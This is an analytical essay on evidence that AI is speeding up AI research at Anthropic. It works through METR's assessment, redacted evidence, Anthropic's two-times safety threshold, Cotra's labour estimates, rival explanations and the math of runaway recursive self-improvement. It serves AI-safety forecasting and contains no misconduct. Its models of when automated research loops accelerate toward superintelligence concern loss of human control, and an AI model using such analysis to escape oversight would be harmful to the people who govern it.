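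METR's data included unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change in slope, as Anthropic had concluded in September. He argues that the internal models rule out that explanation.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with other trend lines. A line that jumps at Mythos Preview and then rises at 1.6 to 1.7 times the old slope also matched the scores quite well. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate.

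Later scores fit the faster pace. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, points out that an unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public one. A commenter there puts the gain over Anthropic's best internal model of September at 4.5 points in about two months, or 27 points a year. The slope since October 2025 on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, and the earlier slope was about 15. (Anthropic appears to have rescaled the index, so these scores are not comparable with those given earlier for Mythos Preview.)

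METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. A remark by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish fits this. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than a fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. If Mythos Preview is one of these models, the outside guess of 10^27 was at least ten times too high. McCandlish's figure suggests that Anthropic got its results more from better methods than from scale, but it does not show how fast the company's compute grew.

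METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's text, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it also includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause.

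Outsiders can therefore examine the rise in scores, but they must mostly rely on METR's account of the cause. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

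METR disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

In an earlier case, Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two but left out detail given in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

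The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects capability to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A small difference in a very uncertain estimate can therefore determine whether the threshold is met, even if research speeds up smoothly.

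### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by far more, perhaps tenfold.

She starts from effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, its growth is the growth in training compute plus the growth in algorithmic gains. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to provide the whole speed-up. Let c be the old growth rate of training compute, a the old growth rate of algorithmic gains, and x the factor by which algorithmic progress must speed up. Then

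c + x·a = 2(c + a), so x = 2 + c/a

Cotra estimates x at roughly 2.5 to 3, which implies that algorithms used to contribute one to two times as much as compute. She then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

A smaller contribution from algorithms would make x much larger. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and Patel and Han's estimates imply a gain of about 1.9-fold a year from better recipes. These figures put x at 4.5, but they leave out gains from post-training, which would lower it.

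Her next assumption is about experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, which takes compute as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a form that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, making research 2.5 times as productive takes 2.5², or 6.25, times as much labour. Her range of 2 to 3 times as productive would take 4 to 9 times as much labour. The table shows how the labour required changes if labour matters more or less than she assumes.

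| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour needed if its weight is two thirds | If its weight is one half | If its weight is one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.8× | 4× | 8× |
| 2.5× | 4× | 6.3× | 16× |
| 3× | 5.2× | 9× | 27× |

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, and faster research uses them up sooner. In the past, hiring and growth in compute made up for this.

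For illustration, suppose research effort (the square root above) used to double every year, just enough to keep algorithms improving steadily. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, new ideas also get harder to find 2.5 times as fast, and effort must grow by 2^2.5, or 5.7-fold, a year. Hiring and compute still only double effort each year, so AI must provide the remaining 2.8-fold growth. Because of the square root, AI's boost to labour must grow eightfold a year. After three months, the boost needed would have risen from 6.3-fold to about 10.5-fold.

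Cotra's own estimate is about tenfold, which she calls very uncertain. She compares it to each researcher having ten working days for every day that passes in the outside world. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get less than ten times as much done as one.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a 12-fold boost from the company's internal models. This is weak confirmation, because people tend to overestimate such gains. In March, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was fourfold, and the company thought that was somewhat too high.

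Kwa's best guess, based on the growth in Anthropic's code by the second quarter of 2026, was that researchers got about 2.5 times as much done. On Cotra's assumptions, that would make algorithmic progress about 1.6 times as fast (√2.5) and overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, near the bottom of METR's range. So either AI helped much more in October than in the spring, or Kwa's guess was too low, or something other than AI caused much of the acceleration.

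### Reinforcement learning as a rival explanation

nostalgebraist suspects that much of it came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's rate of progress on the public index doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, about a year before Anthropic's did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because agents were not good enough at the time. Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning a year later, in which case its doubling needs no new explanation.

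On this reading, the industry as a whole sped up only once. Epoch AI estimates that it progressed by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. If research agents had then doubled the pace again, nostalgebraist says, the industry would be progressing at four times its original speed, but it isn't. This reading also offers a simple explanation for METR's lower ratio of 1.4 across all developers, since OpenAI's faster progress is already part of the earlier trend.

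Scores that Kaplan published in December show how much post-training can achieve. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. However, that 10-point rise between June 2024 and February 2025 is about 15 points a year, which was Anthropic's normal rate, so post-training maintained the company's rate of improvement in that period but did not increase it. For nostalgebraist to be right, Anthropic must have gained much more from reinforcement learning after late 2025 than it had before.

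METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can multiply the compute it spends on reinforcement learning while its total barely changes, as OpenAI did between o1 and o3. METR saw Anthropic's compute figures for the different kinds of training, so it may well have considered this possibility, but readers cannot check its reasoning.

The dates also partly support nostalgebraist. The faster trend starts in October 2025, a month before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the model that made coding agents much more useful. Any help from a new model should also take months to show up in its successors' scores. METR agrees that other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI has since become the main cause. If so, AI's contribution must have grown at about the time the earlier causes faded, because the pace stayed roughly constant.

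Hiring could be one of those causes. dprkay notes that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

The main difficulty for nostalgebraist's account is that pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 at OpenAI and, less clearly, at Anthropic. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it cannot have directly caused this. gw's story of a two-year stall might explain the change at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. At least some of Anthropic's acceleration therefore probably came from better pretraining, and AI may or may not have contributed much to that improvement.

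The two explanations lead to different forecasts. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already takes such a large share of training compute that the share may be impossible to double again. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, progress should slow once the compute used for it can grow only as fast as total compute. If AI labour is the cause, progress should hold its pace or speed up as the models improve. Anthropic's unreleased model from November was still on the faster trend line.

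### OpenAI's researchers and their experiments

OpenAI's models are similar in ability to Anthropic's, so if AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, we would expect a large effect at OpenAI too. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that data OpenAI published on 18 November about its own researchers count against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of coding agents had grown about tenfold since July, and lines of code per person had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing.

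The rise in agent use is weak evidence of better results. OpenAI had earlier reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) explains that this measures how long agents run, so eight hours spent on a failed approach still count as a full workday. Agents have also become expensive. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among the researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day.

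The number of experiments is closer to what matters, but the supply of chips limits it. Giving a researcher ten times as many agents does not give them ten times as many chips to run experiments on. If compute is the bottleneck, one would expect the number of experiments per person to be flat.

Under Cotra's formula, extra labour still helps when compute is the bottleneck. Agents can find bugs before an experiment starts, help to choose better experiments, and get more out of the results. Ten times the labour with the same experiment compute gives 3.2 times the research output, even if the number of experiments stays the same. The flat line is therefore compatible with METR's estimate but does not support it, because researchers would have to learn about three times as much from each experiment as before, and a count of experiments does not measure that. Experiments may also have grown larger,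 which would hide some growth in research. And much of the growth in agent use came too late to have much effect on the models OpenAI had released by November.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures that companies and others could track, because no single one is reliable. The measures include how researchers divide their time, how companies distribute compute, and how much research spending goes to capital instead of labour. OpenAI's report covers researchers' time and compares the cost of agents with the cost of staff, so it partly meets the paper's recommendations.

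### Whether independent research is a threshold

If METR is right, AI roughly doubled the pace of progress before it could do important research by itself. Christiano's view predicts this pattern, in which weaker precursors already make a large difference. On Yudkowsky's view, one might expect the large effect only once the last missing piece is in place.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This also looks like a fast but gradual change. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. Todd considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

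The date depends heavily on which curve is fitted. A straight line through the two figures reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% around the end of that year. An S-curve through the same figures, with steady growth in the log-odds, reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% by early February 2027.

Choosing experiments is one of the skills an independent researcher needs. A test could measure this skill by having models design experiments and draw conclusions while the same coding agent does the programming for every model. If the best models used experimental compute a quarter as efficiently as the best human experts, and their efficiency doubled every three months, they would match the experts in six months.

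The model in this example improves steadily, but a company that is short of chips wastes compute if it lets the weaker of the model and the expert choose the experiments. Steady improvement could therefore lead to a fairly sudden change in who chooses them, at the point where the model overtakes the expert.

Research requires judgement about which problems deserve months of work, as well as which experiments to run. In Anthropic's test of judgement, Claude seldom improved on the next step the company's researchers took when they had chosen well.

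A sharper threshold may come when agents no longer need supervision. A company with 1,000 researchers who can each supervise ten agents can make good use of at most 10,000 agents, however many chips it owns. If the agents could work unsupervised and the company had enough chips for a million of them, it could use 100 times as many. The change would be gradual if supervision took a little less time each year, but abrupt if agents stayed slightly too unreliable to leave alone until one new model became reliable enough. Even then, research would not become 100 times as fast, because the million agents would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

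### The condition for runaway growth

Better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI. Whether this loop keeps accelerating depends on whether each gain in capability speeds up the next one by more than ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency multiplies research effort by f, because better AI does more of the work, and the next doubling takes h times as much effort. Then

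time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × h/f

If f is greater than h, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months.

| h/f | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 months | 0.8 months | 2.2 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 15 months | 45 months | 17 years |

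In the first row, the total would never exceed two and a half years, no matter how many doublings there were. In practice, something would stop the process, such as a shortage of compute or a limit on how good algorithms can get. As with the reactor's k, values slightly above and below 1 give similar results at first and very different results later.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He asks whether the loop would accelerate even if compute stayed fixed.

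METR's findings changed his mind most about the first link. Scores rose by about as much as they would have in two years at the old pace, and he would have expected a gain of that size to add much less labour. He also thinks the third link looks a bit stronger, because progress seems to have become somewhat easier for reasons unrelated to AI's help.

He changed his view of the second link only slightly. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the idea that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. But compute could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. The elasticity of substitution, σ, shows how. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and compute is fixed, unlimited labour can multiply research output by at most

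2^(σ/(1−σ))

This limit is 2 when σ = 0.5, 4 when σ = 2/3, and 16 when σ = 0.8. Algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast, as in Cotra's calculation, would be impossible at σ = 0.5. It would be possible at σ = 2/3, but it would take 14 times the labour instead of 6.3 times and leave little room for further acceleration.

Davidson adds that some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs, in which case fixed compute would slow research further. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it was not confident. Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

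The reports from Anthropic's staff allow a crude check on the condition. In the illustration of Cotra's argument, AI's boost to labour has to grow eightfold a year to keep progress at its new pace, and faster for progress to keep accelerating. The staff's estimates rose from fourfold in March to about twelvefold in the autumn. Tripling in seven months is about 6.6-fold a year, slightly less than the illustration requires. But the two estimates come from different groups, and a small error in either could reverse the result. The check also assumes that hiring and compute keep growing as before. If both stopped growing, the boost would have to grow 32-fold a year.

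Cotra warns that simple extrapolation, with each speed-up compounding on the last, implies superintelligence within a year. Davidson thinks the evidence makes accelerating progress more likely but that "it could still go either way". Even if the condition for accelerating progress isn't met, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress much faster than now.
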